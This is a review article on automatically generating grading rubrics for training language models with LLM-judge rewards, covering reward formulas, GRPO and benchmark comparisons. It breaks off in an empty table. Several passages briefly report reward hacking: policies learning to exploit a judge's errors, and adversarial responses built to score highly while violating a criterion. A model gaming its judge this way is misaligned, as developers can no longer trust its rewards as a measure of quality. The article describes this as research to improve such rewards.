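# Automatic construction of grading rubrics for training language models with LLM judges

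## How a rubric and a judge model produce a training reward

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers. A second language model, the judge, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained tries out answers and shifts towards those that score well. The idea comes from education, where a rubric tells graders which aspects of a piece of work to assess and what good work looks like on each. Physicians or scientists can write rubrics by hand, but doing so for the tens of thousands of prompts in a training set is expensive, so researchers have turned to language models to write them.

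### Why not an answer key or a preference score

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for every answer. In mathematics and programming, a program can easily produce the score by comparing the final result with the known one or running the code against tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A research report can't be scored this way. *The Rules of the Game* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric methods, uses this example: a report should cover the question, draw on reliable sources, stay factually consistent and be readable, and no single test can establish whether it does.

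The older solution is to collect pairs of answers labelled with which is better, train a reward model to predict the labels, and use its output as the reward. This works on any kind of text, but the output is a single number, and the standard behind it is hidden in the reward model's parameters. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models overfit to answer length, formatting quirks and annotator biases, and that they need large volumes of comparisons. A developer can also skip the reward model and ask a capable language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10. This needs no labels, but it leaves the standard unstated, and Liu and colleagues report that the ratings are often inconsistent.

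A rubric states the grading standard explicitly, so a developer can delete a criterion, change its weight, or look up which one an answer failed. Criterion marks also contain more information than a preference. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the marks for two answers are enough to work out which one wins, but knowing which one won does not reveal which criteria either answer met. Rubrics also seem to make grading easier. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges of several sizes pairs of answers to medical questions, one approved by a practitioner and one altered for the test. With a rubric in the prompt, judges of every size preferred the approved answer more often, and the small judges improved the most.

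Whether this makes for better training than a preference score is less clear-cut. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two on the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On IFEval, a benchmark of compliance with formatting instructions, the model's average went from 77.3 to 78.6 after training on checklist scores, and fell to 76.0 with either of two off-the-shelf reward models. On InFoBench, which tests instructions with many constraints, it went from 78.1 to 84.1 with checklists, against 82.0 and 83.5 with the reward models. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chat, one of the reward models won by a large margin. So the paper's title is somewhat stronger than its results. Checklists were the only source of feedback that helped on all five benchmarks, which is a real advantage, but for ordinary conversation a good preference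 model remained hard to beat. (The experiment used the scores to pick a better and a worse answer for each prompt and trained on those pairs, a simpler procedure than the one described below.)

A rubric score is still a proxy for quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress that training pushes the model to pass the rubric as one particular judge applies it, even where that judge makes mistakes.

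### From marks to a reward

The policy is the model being trained. It samples several answers to each prompt, with some randomness so that they differ, and each answer is called a rollout. A criterion is one checkable statement about an answer, and its weight is a number for how much it counts. Criteria that describe faults, such as false claims, have negative weights, which act as penalties. The judge is the language model that compares a rollout with the criteria.

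The judge usually marks each criterion as met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for this kind of grading, calls the judge separately for each criterion, because a judge that sees several at once tends to let its judgment of one influence its judgment of the others. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt and used rubrics of 7 to 20 items, so one call per criterion would require 112 to 320 calls per prompt.

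The usual reward adds the weights of the criteria that a rollout meets and divides by the largest total it could have reached, which is the sum of the positive weights. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, and *RuACT* (2026) both use it. Let $w_j$ be the weight of criterion $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if rollout $i$ meets it and 0 if not. Then

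$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j e_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues note that an answer key fits the same formula, because it is a rubric with one criterion, "matches the known answer", and a weight of 1.

Rezaei and colleagues use the question of how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction as an illustration. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for naming limewater, 3 for saying that the liquid turns milky and 2 for explaining that calcium carbonate causes this. It deducts 4 points for the false claim that carbon dioxide relights a glowing splint (oxygen does that). The positive weights sum to 10. The policy samples four responses.

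| Response | Limewater (5) | Turns milky (3) | Calcium carbonate (2) | Splint error (−4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | – | – | 0.8 | 1.63 |
| B | met | met | met | met | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | – | met | met | – | 0.5 | −0.82 |
| D | met | – | – | – | 0.5 | −0.82 |

Response B includes everything the rubric gives points for, but it scores lower than Response A because its error subtracts more points than mentioning calcium carbonate adds. Response C describes the reaction correctly but omits which liquid to use.

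Published formulas treat penalties differently, but most of these differences matter less than they appear to. Mahmoud and colleagues give credit for avoiding a fault and divide by the sum of the absolute weights, here 14. The four rewards become 0.86, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.64. Every score changes, but the gaps between scores keep the same proportions, and only those proportions affect the training algorithm described below. Gunjal and colleagues phrase faults as virtues ("the response avoids misinformation") so that every weight is positive. Clipping does make a difference. Rao and Callison-Burch clip scores to the range 0 to 1, so a response that makes the splint error and gets nothing right scores 0 instead of −0.4, the same as an empty response.

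A judge can also read the whole rubric and return one overall rating, without an explicit sum. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation. In their experiments it did better overall than adding up fixed weights, which they describe as potentially brittle and hard to tune. It takes one judge call per rollout, but it doesn't show what each criterion contributed. Much of the work on building rubrics depends on knowing that, so the explicit sum is the more useful version to keep in mind.

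### From rewards to a change in the model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the algorithm that most of this research uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same prompt. The result is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In the example, the mean reward is 0.6. The differences from it are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1, and the population standard deviation (dividing by four) is about 0.122, which gives the advantages in the last column of the table. Training then makes the text of A more likely and the texts of C and D less likely. B's reward of 0.6 equals the mean, so it makes B's text neither more nor less likely. Two other terms in the algorithm limit how far the policy can move in one step and how far it can drift from the starting model.

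Only differences within the group affect the advantages. If we add a criterion with weight 2 that all four responses meet, such as "is in English", the rewards rise to 0.83, 0.67, 0.58 and 0.58, but the advantages stay the same. *RuACT* shows that a criterion on which all rollouts get the same mark always cancels out, whatever its weight, except for a negligible effect from the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A criterion can therefore be correct and important but still provide no training signal on that prompt.

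Dividing by the standard deviation can give responses large advantages even when their rewards are nearly equal. If the differences in the example were ten times smaller, with rewards of 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.59, the advantages would still be 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO. With rubrics, a small judging error can therefore produce a large advantage. If four responses all deserve 0.5 and the judge wrongly credits one of them with the calcium carbonate point, that response gets a reward of 0.7 and an advantage of 1.73, which is more than A earned for being clearly the best of its group.

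C and D tie for a different reason. They met different criteria whose weights add up to the same total, so the total doesn't show which criteria each one met. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists, as its first requirement for a GRPO reward, that scores should vary whenever answers differ in quality. It is debatable whether C and D differ in quality, though a reader with a flask in hand would probably prefer D, which at least names the liquid. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with a statistical model of the whole pattern of marks, partly to break such ties. Most methods keep the sum and try to write better criteria.

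### One prompt or a whole task

The limewater rubric is a prompt-level rubric, which can only grade answers to one question, so a training set of 20,000 prompts needs 20,000 of them. A task-level rubric contains criteria that apply to every prompt of a given type, such as "the response contains correct information" or "the response is concise". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places both on a scale from global principles for any input, through criteria for a domain such as medicine, to criteria for a single prompt.

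Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy with a fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts and others with a separate rubric for each prompt. The policy trained with the generic list performed worse. They argue that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires and the likely mistakes in answering it. That is plausible, but the generic list also gave every criterion the same weight, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the criteria's wording.

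Shared criteria can also be useful. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* used a separate checklist for each instruction, but in early runs the policy sometimes gave a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The paper then added a universal requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the response address the request directly, without off-topic material and in a fitting tone. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that weaknesses such as poor use of evidence often recur across many questions, but separate rubrics for each question don't reveal the pattern. It groups the criteria into shared capabilities to find out where the policy is weak.

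### What a builder of rubrics has to decide

Everything above assumes the rubric already exists. In automatic construction, a language model called the rubric generator writes it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that the criteria should be explicit and that a judge should be able to verify each one independently. Construction methods differ considerably in how they work, but anyone designing one must decide where the criteria come from, which to keep, and when to revise them.

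The criteria depend largely on what the generator is given. Liu and colleagues distinguish the prompt alone, the prompt with a good answer or supporting evidence, the prompt with a preference pair (two answers and a label marking the better one), and the policy's own rollouts during training. A generator given a single answer has nothing to compare it with, so it can easily produce criteria that bad answers meet as well as good ones.

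The collected criteria form a candidate pool, which is then narrowed because a generator can produce far more criteria than a rubric can use. Some candidates state the same requirement in different words, and including both would unintentionally double its weight in the sum. Others are too vague for a judge to mark consistently. Some also lack discrimination, the ability to give different marks to responses of different quality, so they use judge calls without changing the advantages.

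A static rubric stays the same while the policy changes during training. In the example, once the policy names limewater in every rollout, the criterion worth half of the positive points no longer affects the advantages, so the two smaller criteria and the penalty determine the whole update. A builder can accept this or write new criteria as training goes on. New criteria preserve differences in reward between rollouts, but they also change the scale, so a score of 0.8 late in training may not be comparable to a 0.8 at the start.

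## Writing a rubric once from a reference answer

The simplest way to get a static rubric is to show a language model the prompt and a good answer, and ask for a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues did this in July 2025 for about 40,000 questions, half medical and half scientific, and trained a small model on the results. Their method is a good first example because it has few parts and they tested several of them separately.

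### The recipe

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics, and its smaller reasoning model o3-mini wrote the science ones. Their instructions were to write 7 to 20 items, depending on how complex the question is. Each item has a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight, and the description starts with one of four labels. Essential items (weight 5) cover critical facts and safety checks, Important items (3 or 4) cover reasoning and completeness, Optional items (1 or 2) cover style and extra depth, and Pitfall items (−1 or −2) describe common mistakes. The average rubric has 7.5 items, close to the minimum.

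One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should get in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full dose comes to 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is only about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. GPT-4o turned this answer into seven rubric items. The two Essential items are applying the dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. Three Important items cover the reason for a partial dose, the steps of the calculation and the patient's data. An Optional item covers what one of the lab values means, and a Pitfall item covers the risks of overcorrection.

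A generator that saw only the question could probably have produced the formula. The figure of 150 is a clinical judgement taken from the reference. Including it makes the rubric more specific but ties it to one clinician's choice, so a response that recommends a different cautious dose fails an Essential item.

Some reference answers contribute much less to the rubric. For a question about the solubility of boric acid, the whole reference answer is that it dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric still has seven items, most of which o3-mini must have taken from the question or from its own knowledge. One item, with a weight of 4, requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word is a misspelling, presumably of "emulsifiers", that o3-mini copied from the question.

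### Scoring with the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues used a weighted sum for explicit aggregation, replacing the generator's numbers with one fixed weight per label: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3, so a response that gets everything right except the dose, an Essential item, scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. The generator's instructions call a response that misses an Essential item invalid, but a plain sum can't enforce that rule.

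The change affects Pitfall items most, because they go from the smallest weights to nearly the largest. They are also awkward to mark, because the scoring is designed for items that describe good qualities, but the generator's instructions require Pitfall items to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The bicarbonate Pitfall item begins "Does not mention the risks". Unless someone reworded it before training, a judge that read it literally would give points to a response that left the risks out.

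In implicit aggregation, the judge considers all the labelled items together and gives a rating from 1 to 10. It can therefore treat a wrong dose as disqualifying, but it isn't required to.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the rubric rewards with two baselines. In both, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric, but in the second it could also compare the response with the reference answer. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

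Implicit aggregation beat the baseline that had no reference answer by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, though these are relative gains on fairly low scores. The paper describes the method's advantage over the baseline that used the reference answer as small but consistent. In a separate comparison of judges on medical data, rubrics raised the policy's score from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

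GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the medical gain could come from the policy learning what that judge rewards. Multiple-choice questions largely avoid this problem, which makes the 7% gain more trustworthy, though it is smaller. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment where a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote rubrics for a weaker judge. The weaker judge became more accurate, but the policies trained with it still learned to exploit it, earning high rewards for answers that the stronger model did not grade as highly.

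The details of the rubric format seem to have a fairly small effect. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with one element of the rubric removed at a time and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. The policy trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%. Keeping only the Essential items lowered the score to 34.9%, removing the Pitfall items left it unchanged, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating the mistakes a policy will make, so the Pitfall items they write are too generic to help. The confusing wording may also have contributed.

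### What the reference answer contributes

To measure the effect of the reference, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, which come with answers and rubrics from physicians, and tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the physicians' answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no rubric and no reference | 23.9% |
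| Rating with the reference in view | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, from the reference | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference alone adds 7.8 points to the plain rating, a rubric alone adds 8.1, and both together add 12.0, so their benefits partly overlap. The weakest rubric variant leads rating with a reference by only 0.3 points, which hardly supports the paper's claim that even this variant is significantly better. The same recipe, apparently, scores 35.9% here and 37.2% in the test of rubric elements, so differences of about a point are probably noise, including the model-written rubrics' apparent advantage over the physicians'.

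Adding the reference also helped more than using a stronger generator. Policies trained with rubrics that six models wrote without references scored between 31.1% and 34.2%, with GPT-4o's rubrics giving the highest score. Rubrics from o3-mini gave 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model without references gave 31.9%, close to o3-mini's score without them.

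The physicians' answers were very useful for writing rubrics, even though imitating them gave the worst policy in the table. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating and refining rubrics, offers a possible explanation. It reports that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly under the benchmark's own expert rubrics. An answer can contain the right dose or warning and still be too short or incomplete. A rubric generator can pick out the specific facts and add what is missing, whereas a policy that imitates the answer also copies its gaps.

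The paper's other evidence for references is weaker. In the test with approved and altered medical answers, rubrics written from references helped judges more than rubrics written without them. But the approved answers appear to be the references themselves. If so, the rubrics written from references described the correct choice, and the test was bound to favour them.

### How close model-written rubrics come to expert ones

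The training results suggest that a model with a good reference can write rubrics about as useful as a physician's, but direct tests of judging are much less encouraging. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a human label for the better one. It focuses on hard cases, such as pairs where the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses.

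Each judge chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the expert rubric. In that order, DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 38.8%, 57.8% and 84.9% of the time, and Gemini-3-Pro was right 57.3%, 60.4% and 82.5% of the time. Across seven judges, expert rubrics beat the judges' own by 22 to 28 points. More computation didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the expert rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own complete rubric.

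One prompt in the benchmark asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB in all cases, which isn't realistic. The expert rubric requires the response to acknowledge this and define what its code supports. The model's rubric checks for particular software libraries and design patterns, so it favours a response that falsely claims to cover everything over one that admits its limits.

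The size of the gap partly reflects the benchmark's focus on pairs where surface features mislead. Because of that focus, several judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The rubric generators also had no reference answers, so the result doesn't directly measure how well Gunjal and colleagues' method works. Training uses rubrics to compare ordinary rollouts over thousands of prompts, so occasional failures of this kind may largely average out. They would still matter wherever the policy learns to produce the misleading kind of answer.

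Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, tried to narrow the gap with RubricDuo, a system that reuses human rubrics written for earlier prompts. It first sorts the old criteria by underlying requirement, such as staying within a budget. For a new prompt, it drafts a rubric from the relevant requirements and similar past cases, then revises each criterion using old criteria that test the same thing, even on unrelated topics. For example, a restaurant rubric that counts a service charge towards the total can improve a criterion about the cost of a hotel.

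Deng and colleagues tested RubricDuo on 230 held-out RubricBench prompts and 255 HealthBench prompts. In the table, recall is the share of the experts' criteria that the generated rubric also contains, and accuracy is how often the judge preferred the better response. CaRG, a competing method, selects from a pool of general evaluation dimensions.

| Rubric | RubricBench recall | RubricBench accuracy | HealthBench recall | HealthBench accuracy |
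|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.96% | – | – |
| From the prompt alone | 39.97% | 47.08% | 15.39% | 40.00% |
| CaRG | 36.15% | 50.88% | 15.37% | 41.28% |
| RubricDuo | 45.97% | 53.34% | 23.49% | 52.03% |
| Human | – | 75.11% | – | 56.08% |

RubricDuo was the most accurate automatic method on both benchmarks, but it trailed the human rubrics by 21.77 points on RubricBench and 4.05 on HealthBench. It closed 22% of the gap between rubrics written from the prompt alone and human rubrics on RubricBench, and about three quarters of that gap on HealthBench.

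The small gap on HealthBench reflects the weakness of the human rubrics as much as the quality of RubricDuo's. The physicians' criteria ranked the better response first in only 56.08% of pairs, which left little room to fall behind. The scoring is also strict, because a tie counts as a failure. RubricDuo's advantage on RubricBench is not secure either. With a newer generator, Qwen3.8-flash, it reached 55.85%, only 0.97 points more than the 54.88% from simply prompting that model for a rubric.

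Tkachenko and colleagues used a finer measure on HealthBench. They graded responses from eight models with both generated and physician-written rubrics, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Their best rubrics, which were generated with the physicians' example answers as input, reached 0.388. This agreement is modest, so the 4-point difference in accuracy doesn't show that the rubrics are nearly interchangeable.

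### Matching an expert is a different test from judging well

The table also shows that agreement with experts' criteria doesn't reliably predict accuracy. On RubricBench, CaRG recovered fewer of the experts' criteria than a rubric written from the prompt alone, yet its judgments were 3.8 points more accurate. RubricDuo recovered about twice the share of experts' criteria on RubricBench that it did on HealthBench, but came much closer to human accuracy on HealthBench.

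Another RubricBench prompt shows why this can happen. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric has three criteria: notice that information is missing, don't calculate with guessed values, and ask for what is needed. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates. A rubric whose only criterion is "asks for the interest rate" would match just one of the three expert criteria, but a judge using it would still pick the right response. Adding an expert criterion that both responses meet would raise recall without helping the judge choose between them.

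Generators can also find useful criteria that the experts left out. Zhang and colleagues count a generated criterion as a hallucination if it has no expert counterpart, and report rates between 54% and 76% for five methods. The term is too harsh for at least some of these criteria, because an expert rubric of four to six items lists only the essentials and can omit valid criteria.

Accuracy is an imperfect measure of rubrics because it also depends on the judge. Even with expert rubrics, judges in the RubricBench experiments misjudged roughly 15% of pairs or more. In one case, the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation, an error that a better rubric would not have fixed.

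Accuracy is more relevant than recall for training, because the policy learns from differences between responses. Recall is still useful for identifying what a generator overlooks. A missing criterion doesn't affect accuracy if all the test responses meet it, but it matters once the policy produces responses that don't.

### What developers report

It is unclear whether any developer has trained a released model on rubrics that another model wrote. Shan and Shao list four model families from Chinese companies (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4) whose technical reports suggest that developers used rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data. For GLM-5, the criteria for chat and role-playing data include instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. They add that developers often document such practices only partially.

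DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models in post-training, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are hard to check automatically, it prepared "rubric-guided RL data" and used a generative reward model to evaluate the policy's outputs. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and answer jointly. DeepSeek says this required only a small, varied set of human annotations, but does not specify in its description of the method whether people or models wrote the rubrics.

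## Extracting criteria from preference pairs and compressing them

A rubric generator can derive criteria from what separates the better answer in a preference pair from the worse one, but those criteria may only make sense for that prompt. In *Auto-Rubric* (October 2025, since revised and retitled), Xie, Huang and colleagues argue that most preferences reflect a few general standards, and that a small number of pairs is enough to find them. Their method turns 70 preference pairs into a single task-level rubric without training any model.

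### Finding criteria that explain one pair

The method starts from a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. Xie and colleagues ran it separately on the datasets HelpSteer3, where people chose the better response, and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, for every step.

The model first reads the pair and its label, and proposes criteria that would put the responses in the right order. It then acts as the judge, ranking the two responses using the criteria but not the label. If it picks the wrong response, it receives the failed criteria with feedback on the error and writes new ones, up to ten times. Criteria that lead to the right choice go into the candidate pool.

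The first drafts of the criteria led to the right choice in 86.1% of pairs on HelpSteer3 and 93.9% on UltraFeedback. Revision raised these rates to 95.8% and 99.2%. The rates overstate how good the criteria are, because the model had access to the right answer when it wrote them, and the test uses the same pair. A judge also gets many pairs right without any rubric, so criteria can pass just by not misleading it.

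A single pair can't show whether a criterion is generally valid. If the better response in a pair happens to be shorter, the criterion "the response is brief" would pass, even if people prefer longer responses for most other prompts. The check also tests all the criteria for a pair together, so a useless criterion can pass alongside a good one.

### Choosing a varied subset by coding rate

The pool soon contains many versions of the same requirement. To remove the repeats, Xie and colleagues convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning as a direction in space. Criteria with similar meanings should point in similar directions. The method then looks for a subset with a high coding rate, a measure of how widely a set of vectors spreads out:

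$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^\top E\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria in the subset, and the columns of $E$ are their embeddings. The matrix $E^\top E$ contains the dot product of every pair of embeddings. If all embeddings have length 1, the dot product is 1 for two identical criteria and 0 for two unrelated ones. The tolerance $\varepsilon$, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how finely the measure separates similar criteria.

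For vectors of length 1, the formula divides a fixed total of $1/\varepsilon^2$, here 4, among the independent directions that the set covers. Direction $i$'s share, $b_i$, is an eigenvalue of the matrix added to $I$, and the score is half the sum of $\ln(1+b_i)$.

| Set of criteria | Budget shares | Coding rate |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion | 4 | ½ ln 5 = 0.805 |
| One criterion and an exact duplicate | 4 | ½ ln 5 = 0.805 |
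| Two unrelated criteria | 2 and 2 | ½ ln 9 = 1.099 |
| Two unrelated criteria and a duplicate of one | 2.67 and 1.33 | ½ ln 8.56 = 1.073 |

Duplicating a lone criterion doesn't change the score, because the whole budget is already in that direction. Adding an unrelated criterion instead raises the score by 0.294. Duplicating one of two unrelated criteria lowers the score by about 0.025, because the logarithm makes the score highest when the budget is split evenly, and the duplicate makes the split uneven. Because redundant criteria can lower the score of a varied set, the selection eventually stops by itself.

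Finding the best subset would take too much computation, so the method selects greedily. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises the coding rate most. It processes ten pairs at a time, each time selecting from both the criteria chosen so far and those from the new batch. It stops when the gain stays below 0.002 for two batches in a row. On HelpSteer3, the gain fell below zero at the sixth batch, and the method stopped at the seventh. By then it had used 70 pairs, about 1.5% of the source data, and selected about 60 criteria.

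### From sixty criteria to five headings

Qwen3-32B condenses these 60 criteria into a rubric of five headings with a few concrete checks under each. For HelpSteer3, the headings are factual accuracy, compliance with requirements, clarity, comprehensive coverage, and fidelity to the narrative and context. Each has four checks, such as answering every sub-question or stating assumptions when information is missing. The final judge reads this whole rubric instead of the original list and ranks the responses, without marking each check or adding up weights.

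Xie and colleagues tested each stage by changing or removing it. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B chose correctly with the resulting rubrics. RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are benchmarks for judges and reward models, and both cover safety, mathematics and general questions.

| Version of the method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 75.55% | 85.67% |
| Criteria written once, without revision | 79.84% | 86.07% |
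| Criteria revised without checking them | 81.98% | 85.79% |
| Random selection instead of coding rate | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Flat list instead of headings | 81.14% | 87.41% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

Selecting criteria by coding rate beat random selection by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.31 on RM-Bench. Randomly selected criteria still provided more than half of the rubric's total gain on RewardBench 2. Checking the criteria against the label mattered on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench 2 revising them without this check worked almost as well.

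Each heading alone is a weak predictor of the human label. When the judge used only one heading and preferred a response, it agreed with the label 59% to 68% of the time, depending on the heading. The rubric seems to work mainly because it combines the headings.

### How the finished rubric performs

With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the HelpSteer3 rubric raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 74.37% to 80.91%, while putting five labelled examples in the prompt instead lowered it to 72.57%. The accuracy with the rubric was also higher than the 78.20% scored by a reward model that the Skywork team trained from Qwen3-8B. Xie and colleagues present this as evidence that a training-free method can match or surpass trained reward models. However, another 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 90.93% over four benchmarks, higher than the Auto-Rubric judges, including much larger ones.

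An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), also comes close. It compresses preference labels into a short list of written principles. The name refers to Constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first. Xie and colleagues ran it themselves, along with the standard judging instructions from Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, with Auto-Rubric's criteria taken from HelpSteer3.

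| Judge | No rubric | Arena-Hard instructions | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.84% | 82.25% | 84.45% | 84.60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.95% | 82.91% | 85.55% | 84.57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.47% | 82.92% | 83.54% | 86.26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.33% | 87.77% | 87.75% | 88.85% |

There is little evidence that Auto-Rubric's extra steps improve on simpler compression. The 0.15-point difference with Qwen3-8B is too small to mean anything, since the standard deviations on individual benchmarks were between 0.2 and 0.4 points when Xie and colleagues repeated their whole method five times with different pairs. With Qwen3-14B, the older method was ahead by about a point. Auto-Rubric's clearest win was with Qwen3-32B, but almost all of it came from JudgeBench, where the older method scored 10 points lower. The two were nearly level on the other three benchmarks.

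### Whether preferences are really so compressible

Xie and colleagues argue that a small amount of data is enough because a compact set of standards governs human preferences, which makes most of a preference dataset redundant. Three of their results fit this view. The coding rate stopped rising after a few batches, repeated runs gave similar accuracy, and the two datasets led to very similar rubrics. Both rubrics had headings on accuracy, requirements, clarity and depth, but the fifth heading was narrative for HelpSteer3 and ethical responsibility for UltraFeedback. With Qwen3-8B, the HelpSteer3 rubric averaged 84.60% and the UltraFeedback rubric 84.42%.

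The first result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the formula guarantees that gains will shrink. With unit vectors and a tolerance of 0.5, the coding rate can never exceed 2, however many criteria the set contains. Sixty completely unrelated criteria would score 1.94, and an unrelated 61st would add only 0.001. The curve would therefore flatten even if people's standards were endlessly varied. At a tolerance of 0.1, the same 61st criterion would add 0.18, so the stopping point depends partly on the tolerance the researchers chose.

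The fall below zero suggests that the new criteria overlapped with those already selected, since an unrelated criterion never lowers the score. But the overlap is measured between sentence embeddings, and two criteria can have similar wording while differing in a way that matters to a judge.

Distance between embeddings also doesn't measure whether a criterion is valid. A mistaken or irrelevant criterion raises the coding rate as much as a sound one if its embedding points in an equally new direction. Greedy selection may even favour odd criteria, because a criterion about one unusual prompt is likely to be further from the rest than another useful criterion about accuracy. The only safeguard is the earlier check against the label, which covers a single pair.

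The judge's existing knowledge could explain much of the remaining evidence. The HelpSteer3 rubric has no heading on safety, yet it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 77.13% to 87.47%. In a C++ example, the heading on requirements led the judge to notice that a function returned a list of numbers instead of the requested pair. The rubric doesn't mention C++, so the judge's knowledge of the language didn't come from the rubric.

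A weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, gained only 1.56 points on RewardBench 2 from the same rubric, compared with 6.54 for Qwen3-8B. But it gained more than Qwen3-8B on RewardBench and RM-Bench, so weaker judges don't always benefit less. With the Arena-Hard instructions, which use no extracted criteria, Qwen3-32B scored 83.22% on RewardBench 2, slightly above Auto-Rubric's 82.27%, but its average across the four benchmarks was lower than with Auto-Rubric.

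So 70 pairs are probably enough to direct a strong judge towards standards it learned in training. That result is useful, but narrower than the claim that 70 pairs contain most of what people prefer. A better test would compare the rubric with five headings that Qwen3-32B wrote without seeing any pairs. If those headings worked equally well, the pairs would add very little.

### An outside audit

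In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) audited Auto-Rubric and other methods for building reusable rubrics, including one of their own. They ran each method on four preference datasets, using 1,000 pairs per dataset to extract criteria and separate pairs to test judges. They checked whether the criteria were well formed, whether different judges gave similar scores, whether the rubrics helped predict human preferences, and how easily a bad response could earn a high score.

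The table shows part of the results. Applicability is the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt, measured only on UltraFeedback. Agreement between judges is 1 when it is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. To measure the attack rate, one model wrote responses meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack succeeded if the judge gave the response at least 7 out of 10 and another model confirmed the violation.

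| Rubric | Criteria (average) | Applicability | Agreement | Successful attacks | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
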